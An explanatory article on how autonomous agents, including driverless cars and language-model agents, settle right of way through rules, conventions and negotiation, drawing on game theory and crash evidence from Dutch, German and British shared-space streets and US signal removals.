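# Explicit rules and emergent coordination among many autonomous agents in one environment

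## The right-of-way problem and four ways to solve it

Coordination is the fitting together of actions by agents that each decide for themselves, such as cars at a junction, traders in a market or programmers changing the same code. A *coordination problem* arises when each agent's best action depends on what the others do and more than one stable outcome is possible. Philosophers and economists worked out much of the theory from the 1960s onwards, with people in mind. Engineers now face these problems too, because driverless cars meet on public streets, and software agents built on large language models (systems trained on text that can also plan and act) often work in the same place at the same time with nobody directing each move.

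The clearest case is right of way. Two vehicles reach opposite ends of a narrow crossing at the same moment, and there is room for only one. A video from July 2024 shows two driverless Waymo taxis in this position, each trying to let the other through. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) attribute the standoff to the cars' caution. Giving way works very well with human drivers, who take the gap, but when both cars do it, they end up in a *deadlock*, where neither moves because each is waiting for the other.

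### The crossing as a game

Each driver can go or yield. Suppose that if both go, they collide and each loses 10. A driver who goes while the other yields gains 2, and the one who yields gets 0. If both yield, each loses 1 in wasted time. In the table, driver A's payoff comes first.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 0 |
| **A yields** | 0, 2 | −1, −1 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing his own choice alone. The crossing has two in which nobody randomises. In the first, A goes and B yields. A's payoff would fall from 2 to −1 if he yielded, and B's would fall from 0 to −10 if he went, so neither has a reason to switch. The same reasoning holds for the second, in which B goes and A yields. The table gives no reason to pick one equilibrium over the other, and each driver would rather be the one who goes. The Stanford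 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives a similar example in which a phone call drops. Each party would prefer that the other pay to ring back, and if both ring at once they get the busy signal.

In a third equilibrium, each driver randomises between going and yielding. Suppose B goes with probability p. A's expected payoff is then −10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 12p from going and −(1 − p) = p − 1 from yielding. A is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which happens at p = 3/13, or about 23%. The game is symmetric, so A goes with the same probability. Both drivers go about 5% of the time (9/169), both yield about 59% of the time, and exactly one goes the remaining 36%. Each driver's expected payoff is −10/13, or about −0.77.

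Both drivers do worse here than they would if one always went and the other always gave way, since even the driver who always gives way earns 0. Trying again doesn't solve the problem. If drivers who had both yielded kept choosing at random with the same odds until at least one moved, an encounter would last about two and a half rounds on average, and 13% of encounters would end in a crash.

The drivers lack a difference between them that both can use. Two agents who see the same table and reason in the same way have no basis for choosing different actions, and copies of one AI model nearly meet this condition. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had thirteen language models play one-shot games against copies of themselves, with no communication. They scored each result from −1 (the worst joint outcome) through 0 (the worst symmetric equilibrium) to +1 (the best joint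 outcome). Many models did well in games where the players had to match. In games where the players had to act differently, several of the smaller, freely downloadable models scored below −0.5. In Chicken, a close relative of the crossing, most of the thirteen scored near zero, but two larger commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, stayed well above zero. So some copies can overcome this difficulty, though the study can't show whether the larger models' advantage came from capability or from how their providers ran them.

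An asymmetry between agents, such as a difference in labels, settles priority only if both agents draw the same conclusion from it. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model ten steps to collect eight balls, where a ball counted only if exactly one agent reached for it. With identical prompts and no randomness in the models' output, the pair never finished. Naming one agent Leader and the other Follower changed nothing, because neither title fixed which balls belonged to whom. The agents kept reaching for the same ball and then both correcting in the same direction. Yuan and colleagues then had each agent work out its own share of the work from the scene and its title. Across their whole set of tasks, which also included targets the agents had to take together, success reached 99.6%, against 71.1% for agents that tried to predict their partner.

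### What a traffic light adds

A fair traffic light at the crossing would show green to A and red to B half the time, and the reverse the other half. If both drivers obey it, each gets 2 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 1 instead of −0.77.

Obeying the light is also in each driver's own interest, even without police. A driver with a green light expects the other to yield, so the payoff is 2 for going and −1 for yielding. A driver with a red light expects the other to go, so the payoff is 0 for yielding and −10 for going.

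The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the general idea in 1974 under the name *correlated equilibrium*. A common device draws a joint outcome from a known probability distribution and gives each player only his own part of it, as a recommendation. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player who sees his recommendation, and expects the others to follow theirs, can raise his expected payoff by deviating. Tim Roughgarden's lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) use the traffic light as the standard example of a correlated equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the players' choices are statistically independent. If two drivers each went half the time, independently, they would crash in a quarter of their meetings. With a traffic light, each driver still goes half the time, but the two never go together.

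Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, later showed that the outcome must be a correlated equilibrium if it is common knowledge that all the players maximise expected utility and treat doubts about one another like any other uncertainty. The proof needs a common prior, meaning that differences in the players' probability estimates come only from differences in their information. This is a demanding assumption for machines from rival manufacturers. There are usually many correlated equilibria, and the theorem does not determine which one the players will reach, but a planner can choose among them. *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (2026) treats this choice as a linear program, a standard optimisation problem, to find the distribution that is best for the whole system among those that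 every agent has reason to obey.

Whether a driver does better by obeying the light depends on how likely the other driver is to go. At this crossing, a driver is indifferent between going and yielding when that chance is 3/13. With a green light, going is better as long as the chance that the other driver runs the red is below 3/13. With a red light, yielding is better as long as the chance that the other driver is coming is above 3/13, so a driver who can see that the road is empty has no selfish reason to wait.

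Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, derives a limit of this kind for a version of the game in which both cars stopping is the best joint outcome. A planner would like to show red to both sides often, but the more often this happens, the safer it is to run a red light. Let L be the gain from going instead of stopping when the other car stops, divided by the gain from stopping instead of going when the other car goes. If the light never shows green to both sides, drivers keep obeying it only while the share of signals that are red for both is below 1/(1 + 2L), which is one third when L is 1.

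None of this requires a central authority with the power to compel, because well-chosen decisions can make enforcement unnecessary. *Noncooperative Virtual Queue Coordination via Uncertainty-Aware Correlated Equilibria* (2026) applies the scheme to airlines waiting in a virtual queue. A coordinator draws a joint plan and privately recommends to each airline its own part, which the airline is free to ignore.

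### Convention, focal point and norm

Drivers can settle who goes first at many crossings without a traffic light. On a village bridge, the car coming uphill may always go first, even without a sign requiring it. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account of such habits in 1969. He called a regularity in a recurring situation a *convention* when everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers that everyone conform provided that all but one do. People must also have roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Finally, there must be an incompatible regularity that they would prefer everyone to follow if nearly everyone already did. Driving on the right meets this last condition because driving on the left would have worked as well.

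Lewis added that all this must be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Coordination can fail when this condition isn't met. Two driverless cars could both have the rule "uphill goes first" and still get stuck at the bridge if neither program relies on the other to apply it. Philosophers have nonetheless criticized the condition as too demanding.

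The economist Robert Sugden objects that some conventions don't solve coordination problems in Lewis's sense. In his example, two people contest an object, and custom awards it to whoever already holds it. The person who backs down would much rather the holder backed down too, so he doesn't want the holder to follow the custom. This objection doesn't apply to the crossing, because a yielding driver gets 0 if the other car goes and −1 if it also yields, and so wants the other driver to follow the custom and go.

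To explain how a convention starts, Lewis drew on Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling noticed that people who can't communicate often coordinate on whichever option stands out, called a *focal point*. When two strangers try to name the same number between 1 and 100, only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs match, yet people often converge on 1, 50 or 100. At a crossing, what stands out has to be a difference between the drivers, such as who arrived first. A focal point can then become a convention through repeated meetings.

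Language models also have focal points, but not always the same ones as people. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than twenty models the questions that earlier experimenters had given people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where agreement often depended on culture. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant answer eliminated the difference. All of these were matching tasks, which are easier for like-minded agents than taking turns. Still, a person and a machine at the same crossing may find different facts obvious.

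Designers who distrust arbitrary conventions can make coordination harder. Hayler and colleagues wrote principles for language-model agents that warned them against any plan that depends on a role assignment that could equally be reversed. The principles helped in a signalling game with a safe fallback, but they backfired for one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, in a game where two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both are on it. One agent has to go first, and any reason for choosing one of two identical agents could equally favour the other. With the principles, failures rose from 14% to 30%, as agents stood at the edge, each waiting for the other to cross.

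The same study turned the Waymo standoff into a game called Narrow Tunnel, in which copies of one model did well without the principles. In 50 attempts each, Grok 4.1 Fast never failed and GPT-5.2 failed once. However, these agents could try again over many turns, and each model played only with copies of itself. When models instead wrote complete programs in advance, results across the study's games were much worse for pairs of separately written programs than for programs paired with themselves.

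A *norm* is a shared standard whose breach other agents disapprove of or punish. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because a person who breaks one acts against his own preferences and everybody else's, and people reproach him for it. Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, since rational agents could keep up a convention without ever blaming anyone. The distinction matters in practice because a convention sustains itself only where breaking it hurts the one who breaks it. Running the empty red light doesn't hurt the driver, so compliance there depends on disapproval or a fine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, people comply with norms out of a conditional preference, wanting to conform if they believe that others will. Puelma Touzel similarly defines a norm mathematically as a prescription for one's own behaviour together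 with a description of how the other party should behave.

### Who makes the rule and who decides the case

People who argue over "central" and "decentralised" coordination often confuse who makes the rule with who decides each encounter. Either a designer or the population that lives under the rule can make it, and either a central controller or the parties themselves can decide each encounter. These questions need separating because one can have a centralised answer while the other doesn't. At a stop sign, for example, a highway authority chose the rule, but the drivers who meet there apply it themselves.

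| Mechanism | Example | Who makes the rule | Who decides the encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | Traffic light | A designer | A centre |
| Explicit rule | Stop sign | A designer | The parties |
| Convention | Local driving custom | The population | The parties |
| Negotiation | Wave of the hand | Nobody beforehand; the population supplies only the meaning of the gesture | The parties |

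One combination, a central controller whose authority comes from the population, has no row of its own. For example, a bystander may start directing cars at a junction during a power cut, and drivers go along with it. Because one person decides each case, this arrangement belongs with central control.

Real junctions combine these mechanisms. A driver with a green light may still wave a cyclist across. Shared-space streets, which remove most signals and signs, rely almost entirely on the mechanisms in the last two rows of the table. Those two mechanisms also produce *emergent coordination*, which is orderly joint behaviour that nobody prescribed.

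Negotiation depends more than the others on *legibility*, the degree to which an observer can tell early, from an agent's behaviour or signals, what it is going to do. In the table of payoffs, each driver chooses without knowing what the other will do. If B can see that A has already started to slow down, B goes, and they reach one of the two good outcomes without a light or a custom. The drawback is that whoever commits first gains an advantage, because a driver who visibly refuses to slow down leaves the other with no better option than to yield.

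### What to judge a mechanism on

Two of the criteria come from the table: collisions are the top-left cell and delay is the bottom-right. A mechanism can reduce one by increasing the other. For example, if all drivers always yielded, there would be no collisions, but nobody would get across.

Deadlock should be counted separately from delay, because the average wait can look acceptable even when a few encounters never end. The single −1 for mutual yielding doesn't capture this, since it covers only one lost round. Two people who both hesitate will usually get out of step eventually, but two copies of the same deterministic program, given the same inputs, will keep making the same choice.

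An equilibrium is not necessarily fair. A priority road and a fair traffic light produce the same total payoff of 2 at each meeting, but the priority road gives all of it to the same side every time. The table also assumes that a crash hurts both parties equally, which is false when one of them is on foot. Because a pedestrian has much more to lose, he will step back from any driver who seems unwilling to stop, and a custom of letting the heavier party through is as stable as a fair one. How the weaker party fares therefore needs to be measured separately from stability and total payoff.

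The last criterion is what happens when a part fails. If a traffic light fails, drivers are back in the original game with nothing to coordinate them, unless they share a fallback. A custom has no equipment to break, but it works only among those who know it, and a visitor or a newly installed program may not. Such a failure affects one crossing at a time, while a controller that serves a whole district can fail at every crossing at once.

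## Shared space: streets where users settle priority themselves

The Dutch traffic engineer Hans Monderman developed shared space in the province of Friesland from the late 1970s by removing most kerbs, road markings, signals and signs. He and the British urban designer Ben Hamilton-Baillie later made it known across Europe through a project funded by the European Union. These streets are a rare full-scale test of how well road users can coordinate through convention and negotiation without a controller.

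In *Shared Space*, Hamilton-Baillie (2008) compares a shared-space street to an ice rink. Nobody directs the skaters, yet they circle in roughly the same direction, with beginners on the outside and faster skaters on the inside. But two skaters who collide are about equally likely to get hurt, whereas a pedestrian hit by a vehicle weighing a tonne or more is more likely to be hurt than its driver. Much of the dispute over shared space is about that difference.

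### Monderman's chain of causes

Monderman became head of road safety for his region in 1978, when the Netherlands was worried about rising casualties among child pedestrians. In the village of Oudehaske, he used landscaping that brought out the character of the place instead of humps, chicanes and signs. According to Hamilton-Baillie, speeds fell by more than 40%, compared with about 10% for conventional traffic calming. In 1992, the village of Makkinga removed all standard signs, signals and road markings. Edquist and Corben (2012) point out in *Potential application of Shared Space principles in urban road design* that Monderman did not publish the results of these schemes. The early success stories therefore rest largely on what he and his supporters reported.

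According to the theory behind shared space, lanes, kerbs and priority signs make a road look as if it belongs to drivers, and they behave accordingly. If engineers remove these features, drivers can no longer assume that everybody else will keep to their own strip, and that uncertainty should make them slow down. At low speed, drivers and other people have time to notice each other, make eye contact and settle priority with a glance, a gesture or a slight change of pace. Garrick (2018), in *Care to Share?*, puts the threshold for eye contact at about 20 mph (32 km/h), which is also roughly the speed below which a crash seldom causes severe injury.

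The link between uncertainty and lower speed rests on *risk compensation*, an idea Hamilton-Baillie took from the geographer John Adams. People adjust their behaviour to the danger they perceive. If a highway authority widens a road, drivers go faster, which cancels part of the safety gain. Shared space is meant to use this effect in reverse, by making a street feel more dangerous so that people take more care. The street becomes safer overall only if the extra care outweighs any real danger the redesign adds.

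Edquist and Corben find support for only part of this. Drivers do speed up when centre lines and edge lines are clear, and they slow down on roads that are narrow or look narrow. They also slow down when they can't see far ahead, but not enough to react to something that comes out of the hidden area. People also get used to danger. Those who know a railway crossing well are less likely to look for a train, and a street that feels uncertain in its first month may likewise feel ordinary after two years.

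Monderman accepted that about 15% of drivers would behave badly whatever the rules were. Edquist and Corben worry about the effect on other drivers, many of whom feel pressure to keep up with the cars around them. If enough people speed through a shared street, speeding becomes the custom there, and pedestrians lack the crossings an ordinary road would have given them.

Lower speed is also not enough to make shared space work, because people must use the extra time to read each other. In the crossing game from the previous section, a crash gave each driver a payoff of −10. Suppose lower speeds changed this to −3. In the equilibrium where drivers randomise without reading each other, each would now go half the time instead of 23%. Their average payoff would rise slightly, from −0.77 to −0.5, because crashes would be milder, but they would collide in a quarter of their meetings instead of 5%.

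### Rules that stay in force

Traffic law still applies on shared streets. At the De Drift junction in Drachten, a Friesland town where Monderman rebuilt several junctions, drivers must give way to traffic from the right. Most schemes also have a low speed limit. German law requires every road user to show consideration for others, whatever the street looks like.

Road users sometimes follow custom instead of the written rule. *A discrete choice model for solving conflict situations between pedestrians and vehicles* (2017) describes a shared street near the railway station in Bergedorf, a district of Hamburg. Vehicles have legal priority and may drive at up to 20 km/h, and pedestrians are supposed to wait for a gap. On video, drivers and pedestrians negotiated who would go first, and often let each other through as a courtesy. A driverless car that followed only the written rule would misjudge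 what people on this street expect.

Monderman wanted to deregulate only some roads. He distinguished a "traffic world" of motorways and main roads, where strangers pass at high speed and need uniform signs, from a social world of villages and town centres. He wanted a fast, regulated network beside the slow one. With both, a driver who has covered most of a journey quickly loses little time by driving slowly through the last few streets, and through traffic has another route. The German town of Bohmte, for example, redesigned its main street after a bypass made this possible.

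### The crash records

The best-known scheme is the Laweiplein in Drachten, where a roundabout with fountains and informal crossings replaced a junction with traffic lights. Hamilton-Baillie dates the change to 2002. Garrick gives 2003, as does *Drachten Bloeit!* (2024), a draft plan by Gemeente Smallingerland, the municipality that includes Drachten. Both dates fit the reconstruction period of 2001 to 2003 in the official evaluation, which a college in Leeuwarden carried out in 2007 and which Edquist and Corben reproduce with later figures.

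Peak-hour traffic at the Laweiplein grew from 1,407 vehicles in 2000 to 1,854 in 2005, but the average delay fell from 50 seconds to between 15 and 30, depending on the route. The table gives the crash counts that Edquist and Corben collected for this and three other sites.

| Site | Rebuilt | Vehicles per day | Crashes before (injuries) | Crashes after (injuries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laweiplein, Drachten | 2001–2003 | 18,000, later 22,000 | 31 (4) in 1998–2000 | 4 (0) in 2004–2006 |
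| De Drift, Drachten | 1998 | 15,000 | 20 (1) in 1994–1997 | 16 (3) in 1999–2002; 21 (6) in 2003–2006 |
| Rijksstraatweg, Haren | 2003 | 8,000 | 35 (3) in three years | 17 (0) in three years |
| Bremer Strasse, Bohmte | 2008 | 12,600 | 31 (6) in 2004–2007 | 12 (0) in January–August 2009 |

Other accounts of the Laweiplein don't match these counts. Hamilton-Baillie writes that average annual injury rates fell from 8.3 to 1. The table has only four injury crashes in the three years before the work began, so his figures probably cover crashes of every kind. Garrick cites a city engineer who put the fall in accidents at about 20%, far less than the table implies. All three accounts report fewer crashes, but a single figure for the Laweiplein could mislead unless it's clear which crashes it counts.

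Edquist and Corben regard it as unknown how much the shared-space design added to the improvement, because crashes normally fall when a roundabout replaces traffic lights, as Gerlach, Methorst and colleagues noted in 2008. Hamilton-Baillie himself considered a small roundabout essential at this volume of traffic. A roundabout makes all vehicles circulate in the same direction, so drivers have much less to negotiate. Poynton in Cheshire, one of the best-known British schemes, likewise leads cars around two paved circles at its main junction. Neither scheme shows that drivers could manage heavy traffic by courtesy alone.

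De Drift is a better test because it has no roundabout. Its total number of crashes hardly changed over twelve years, but injuries rose from one to three to six in successive four-year periods, and most of the injury crashes involved cyclists. One arm of the junction carries about 7,000 bicycles a day. The numbers are small, and more cycling could explain part of the rise. Still, the junction's record is one of the longest for any shared space, and it shows no sign that people became safer as they learned to use it.

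Haren, a suburb of Groningen, has a better record. Its shopping street lost its centre line, traffic signals, cycle lanes and high kerbs. Crashes halved, and nobody was injured in the next three years. Hamilton-Baillie adds that speeds fell by about 5 km/h, but the local bus company found its journey times more reliable.

Crashes rose in Bohmte after the work, but injuries fell. The street had 12 crashes in the first eight months of 2009, compared with about eight a year before the work, and none of the 12 caused an injury. One would expect this if people drive more slowly but misjudge each other more often, though eight months is far too short to establish that. Most users considered the project a success but felt less safe than before.

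The safety evidence is weakest for the scheme in Ashford, Kent. Engineers there broke up a four-lane, one-way ring road in 2007–2008, removed traffic lights, signs and guard rails, and lowered the speed limit to 20 mph. Drivers averaged about 25 mph. A report on the county council's website gave a 44% fall in accidents, and in 2010 a councillor said the area had been accident-free since its launch. But police figures obtained by a local newspaper show three crashes in 2009 and three in 2010. Edquist and Corben found no official evaluation of the scheme's effect on crashes.

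Across eighteen shared-space sites, crash rates were not consistently higher or lower than on comparable conventional streets. Some results contradict well-known success stories. Hamilton-Baillie writes that serious accidents fell at a junction in Oosterwolde, but the available records show no injury crashes in the five years before the change and a serious one in the three years after. In Makkinga, two junctions had no injury crashes in the four years before a 1997 redesign but two in the four years after. By contrast, the central junction of Christiansfeld in Denmark went from an average of three deaths or serious injuries a year to none in three years.

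Many of these comparisons follow a site for only a few years, which leaves little time for the novelty to wear off, and few include an unchanged site for comparison. Authorities also often rebuild a junction after an unusually bad spell, so the next few years would probably have been better even without the changes, an effect called *regression to the mean*. This is a weak explanation for the Laweiplein, where crashes were high in two successive three-year periods (26 and then 31), but it could matter a great deal at sites with only a handful of crashes.

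Kensington High Street in London shows why comparison sites matter. It lost its guard rails and many of its signs in 2000 but kept its signals, so it isn't a shared space. Early figures showed that crashes there fell by almost 49%, but crashes fell by 37% across the whole borough over the same period, so most of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

Supporters can fairly reply that the evidence doesn't show shared space to be dangerous either. In *Shared Space: Safe or Dangerous?*, Methorst and colleagues (2007) concluded that safety had improved in all the showcase projects they examined. But they criticized the design and suspected that one based on Sustainable Safety, the Dutch approach to building safer roads, would have improved safety more. SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, similarly says that nobody has established that shared space is safer than a traditional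 layout, and that somebody should do so before it spreads widely.

### What near misses can show

Crashes at a single junction are so rare that a reliable count takes years. Researchers therefore film streets and study near misses, which are far more common. A *surrogate safety measure* quantifies how close two road users came to colliding.

In *Analysis of pedestrian-vehicle traffic conflicts in street designs*, Kaparias, Bell and colleagues (2013) compared traffic conflicts on Exhibition Road, a London street with several large museums, before and after its conversion to shared space. They analysed 25 hours of video from August 2008, when it was a dual carriageway, and 25 hours from late 2011, just after the conversion. They counted a conflict only if someone had to brake, speed up or swerve to avoid a collision, so a driver who stopped for a pedestrian out of courtesy didn't count. They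 graded each conflict from 1 (slight) to 4, using the time and distance left before the collision and the severity and complexity of the evasive action.

Conflicts fell from 128 to 104 while many more people crossed, so the rate per 1,000 pedestrians dropped from 9.36 to 5.34. The results for individual locations are much less favourable to shared space. Most of the improvement came from Thurloe Street, which the redesign closed to through traffic and where conflicts fell from 56 to 12. The combined rate for the other four locations rose slightly, from about 7.5 to 8.0. At the two spots where cars and pedestrians now share a single surface, conflicts doubled from 12 to 24, although vehicle traffic had almost halved. Three were serious, compared with none before.

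More people were crossing at these two spots, and the counts are small. The second set of recordings also came less than a month after the work ended, when drivers and pedestrians were still getting used to the layout. Kaparias and colleagues regard the overall result as favourable, but their data support removing through traffic more strongly than mixing it with pedestrians.

Orsini, Batista and colleagues (2023), in *Before-after safety analysis of a shared space implementation*, estimated crashes from near misses on a street beside a kindergarten in Sambruson di Dolo, a village of about 5,000 people near Venice. Six cameras recorded the street for just under four hours on one day in 2017 and again on one day in 2020, after its conversion to shared space.

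They measured each encounter by the *time to the avoided collision point*. For a car and a pedestrian, this is the time the second of them would take to reach the point where their paths cross if both kept their present speed and direction. If the pedestrian is 1 second away from that point and the car 1.5 seconds away, the value is 1.5 seconds. The older measure, time to collision, would give no value here because the two would narrowly miss each other.

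An encounter counts as a conflict if this time falls below a threshold u. Orsini and colleagues used extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events, to estimate how often a conflict would become a crash. Let x be how far the time falls below u. In the distribution they fitted, the probability that a conflict's time is at least x below u is (1 + x/u)^−k, where k describes how quickly the more dangerous cases become rare. In a crash the remaining time is zero, so x equals u and the probability that a conflict becomes a crash is 2^−k.

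| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold u | 1.60 seconds | 1.70 seconds |
| Conflicts observed | 8 | 5 |
| Estimated k | 10.9 | 11.3 |
| Probability that a conflict becomes a crash | 0.00054 | 0.00039 |
| Expected crashes per year, school-day peak hours | 0.86 | 0.40 |

This gives an estimated fall in crash risk of 53%. The method is sensible because it uses how close the near misses were as well as how many there were. But eight conflicts and five conflicts are very little data. If nothing had changed and conflicts occurred at random, thirteen of them would split at least as unevenly as eight to five more than half the time. The distribution gives reliable results from about 20 observations, and earlier studies had used no fewer than 13. Orsini and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also had no comparison site and no crash records to check the estimate against, and the second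 recording was made during the pandemic, when traffic was 19% lower in the middle of the shared area. They offer the case mainly as a demonstration of the method.

Their speed measurements are more reliable. Cars passed the kindergarten at more than 30 km/h before the change and about 26 km/h after it, still above the new limit of 20. On a sharp bend they went faster than before, probably because removing the pavement had widened the roadway. Speeds fell most, to almost half their previous level, at a new raised pedestrian crossing outside the shared area.

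Near misses also can't show who has stopped using a street. If an elderly man finds it frightening and takes another route, he doesn't appear in the video, and his absence makes the street look safer.

### Who gives way

Methorst and colleagues described shared space as a compromise for streets where planners can't limit car traffic, and argued that it puts pedestrians and cyclists at a disadvantage. A reason to expect this, discussed in the previous section, is that the party with more to lose in a crash will back down.

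The results from Sambruson fit that prediction. Signs at both entrances gave pedestrians priority, but drivers inside the shared area were no more likely than before to let pedestrians and cyclists go first, and if anything slightly less likely. The new raised crossing, which marked priority explicitly at one spot, had more effect than the general invitation to negotiate. Near it, the share of encounters in which the driver gave way rose from 16% to 41%. In the closest encounters across the whole site, drivers who were on course to go first gave way somewhat more often, with 7 of 24 doing so after the change compared with 3 of 20 before.

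British researchers Simon Moody and Steve Melia found that most pedestrians in Ashford avoided their most direct route, often gave way to cars, and had felt safer with the old layout. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) summarises other British work with similar results. Pedestrians still looked for formal crossings, sometimes walking further to use them, and felt anxious near fast cars and at peak hours. They expected to feel safer where cars were slow, pedestrians were numerous and the lighting was good.

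Pedestrians do better where those conditions hold. Streetsblog USA's *Study shared space slows drivers but speeds up traffic* (2016) describes a comparison of several sites where pedestrians crossed with little or no hesitation. Drivers' speeds ranged from about 5 mph on the Sonnenfelsplatz in Graz, Austria, which has no kerbs or crosswalks, to close to 10 mph at a traffic circle in Normal, Illinois, which has painted crosswalks. At Skvallertorget, a square beside a university campus in Norrköping, Sweden, cars average 16 to 21 km/h, and 70% of surveyed pedestrians said they could cross without stopping. Redesigning a city-centre street in Auckland brought more pedestrians, who also stayed longer.

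These are all places where many people walk and even the fastest drivers go slowly. Ashford had few pedestrians on much of its ring road, and its drivers went about twice as fast as those in Norrköping. Drivers seem to make a custom of courtesy only where there are enough pedestrians for them to expect, and a single person at the kerb has little power to make a steady line of cars stop.

Amsterdam removed the inequality almost entirely in the shared space it opened behind its central station in November 2015, where pedestrians mix with cyclists and cars can't enter. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Monitoring Shared Spaces Amsterdam CS* explains that the city chose the design because so many flows cross there, which shows where planners trust negotiation most. The city's researchers recorded conflicts for three months but made no judgement about safety, so their work doesn't establish how well negotiation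 works there.

### People who cannot make eye contact

Shared space removes the kerbs that blind pedestrians find with a cane and the beeping signals they listen for, and relies instead on eye contact, which they can't use. A driver who expects pedestrians to look out for themselves may also assume that a blind pedestrian has seen the car.

Edquist and Corben list other groups that shared space puts at a disadvantage. Deaf people may not hear a vehicle or bicycle behind them. People who walk slowly can't easily get out of the way. Children, some older people and people with cognitive impairments may be confused without a clear cue for when to cross. Many may stay away, which would make the crash statistics look better. By 2012, researchers had paid little attention to these groups, apart from a series of studies by the British charity Guide Dogs.

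Hamilton-Baillie admitted that the design needed better navigation aids for people with poor sight, and that some older and blind people in Norrköping remained uneasy. The usual remedy is a strip of textured paving that a cane or foot can detect, with a zone behind it that cars can't enter. Edquist and Corben recommend this, along with consulting disabled people before the design is settled. The remedy restores part of the separation that shared space was supposed to remove. In Bohmte, sighted pedestrians and cyclists also kept behind the textured lines, so people on foot shared the edge of the street with bicycles. Methorst and colleagues thought it fortunate that designers rarely applied the principle as strictly as its name suggests.

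In 2011 the British government issued guidance encouraging designs in which all users share the space instead of following clearly defined rules. In July 2018 the Department for Transport withdrew that guidance and asked local authorities to pause new shared-space schemes with a level surface, meaning no kerb between pedestrians and vehicles. The request had no legal force and left existing schemes in place. The department soon clarified that it applied to busy places such as high streets and town centres, not to quiet residential streets. Revised national guidance on accessible streets followed in January 2022.

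### Drachten two decades on

In 2008 Hamilton-Baillie wrote that pedestrians and cyclists at the Laweiplein very rarely had to wait long at the kerb, and that he saw few signs of courtesy fading over time. In its 2024 plan, the municipality describes the square as mainly a barrier for pedestrians and cyclists. It calls for more greenery, easier crossings and a review of how much room traffic needs, with work to begin in 2026 or 2027. This planners' assessment includes no new crash counts, so it doesn't overturn the earlier safety record, but it does suggest that a junction where traffic flows smoothly may still be unpleasant to walk through.

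Speeding has been a problem for longer on De Kaden, a nearby street of shops and bars. Engineers had earlier removed the traffic lights at one of its crossroads and used coloured surfaces and trees instead. In 2001 the crossroads had seven crashes, compared with an average of about three a year before the change, and the authorities cut the speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h. A redesign in 2019 widened the pavements and moved cyclists onto the roadway. In 2024 the municipality still reported that drivers often exceeded the limit and that this was a major reason people felt unsafe.

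In April 2025 the municipality of Smallingerland began a trial closure of De Kaden to through traffic (Gemeente Smallingerland, 2025). A gate shut off the square in the middle of the street from 5 p.m. to 7 a.m. and all day on Sundays, but drivers could still reach the shops from either end. The closure doesn't affect the De Drift junction. It also doesn't clearly show whether shared space works, because De Kaden by then had separate pavements, one-way carriageways and parking bays.

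The trial reduced through traffic and made people feel safer, according to the municipality's subsequent decision of 1 December, *Verkeersbesluit Stremming De Kaden* (Gemeente Smallingerland, 2025). The evaluation included traffic counts and a survey of more than 1,300 people. The municipality extended the closure indefinitely and moved its start to 6 p.m. at the request of local businesses. It will decide on a long-term layout in connection with sewer works planned for 2028 to 2030.

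## What happens when traffic signals are removed

Cities that remove traffic signals usually replace them with stop signs or a roundabout, so drivers apply an explicit rule themselves instead of following central control. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration advises engineers to choose the replacement first and then flash or cover the signals for at least 90 days. Stop-sign conversions are a cleaner test than shared space because the junction keeps its shape and only the way of settling priority changes. Shared-space schemes often changed kerbs, markings and speeds at the same time.

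### Stop signs in place of signals

Much of the case for removing signals rests on evidence from Philadelphia. A 1977 state ruling disallowed signals at junctions with little traffic, and the city removed 462 signals the following year, as Speck (2018) recounts in *For a More Walkable City, Replace Signals with All-Way Stops*. It replaced almost all of them with all-way stops, where drivers on every approach must stop and whoever stops first goes first.

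In *Crash Reductions Related to Traffic Signal Removal in Philadelphia* (1997), Persaud, Hauer and colleagues estimated how removing signals affected crashes where one-way streets cross. Nobody can observe how many crashes a junction would have had if its signal had stayed, and its earlier record alone is a poor guide because of regression to the mean.

They therefore used a comparison group of one-way crossings with signals to work out how many crashes of each type such a junction normally has at a given traffic volume. An *empirical Bayes* estimate combines this norm with the junction's own record. Suppose similar junctions average 2 crashes a year and this one had 5 in the year before the signal was removed. If the norm and the record get equal weight, one would expect 3.5 crashes in the next year with the signal still there. If 3 happen after its removal, the fall is 14%, whereas comparing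 5 with 3 directly would suggest 40%.

On this basis, crashes at the converted junctions were about 24% below the expected number. Rear-end crashes fell by 29%, crashes involving pedestrians by 18%, and right-angle and turning crashes by 24%. The CMF Clearinghouse, a US database of such estimates, gives the figure for right-angle and turning crashes a standard error of 10 percentage points, or 14 after an adjustment. With the larger error, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about half to a very small rise.

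The Clearinghouse lists the result under *Remove unwarranted signal (one-lane, one-way streets, excluding major arterials)*, and these restrictions matter. A signal is "unwarranted" if its junction doesn't meet the official criteria for having one, usually because there is too little traffic. Where two one-lane, one-way streets cross, nobody has to turn across oncoming traffic and at most two drivers are at the front at any moment, so it is easy to tell whose turn it is. Where two-way streets cross, four drivers may be waiting, and some may want to turn across oncoming traffic.

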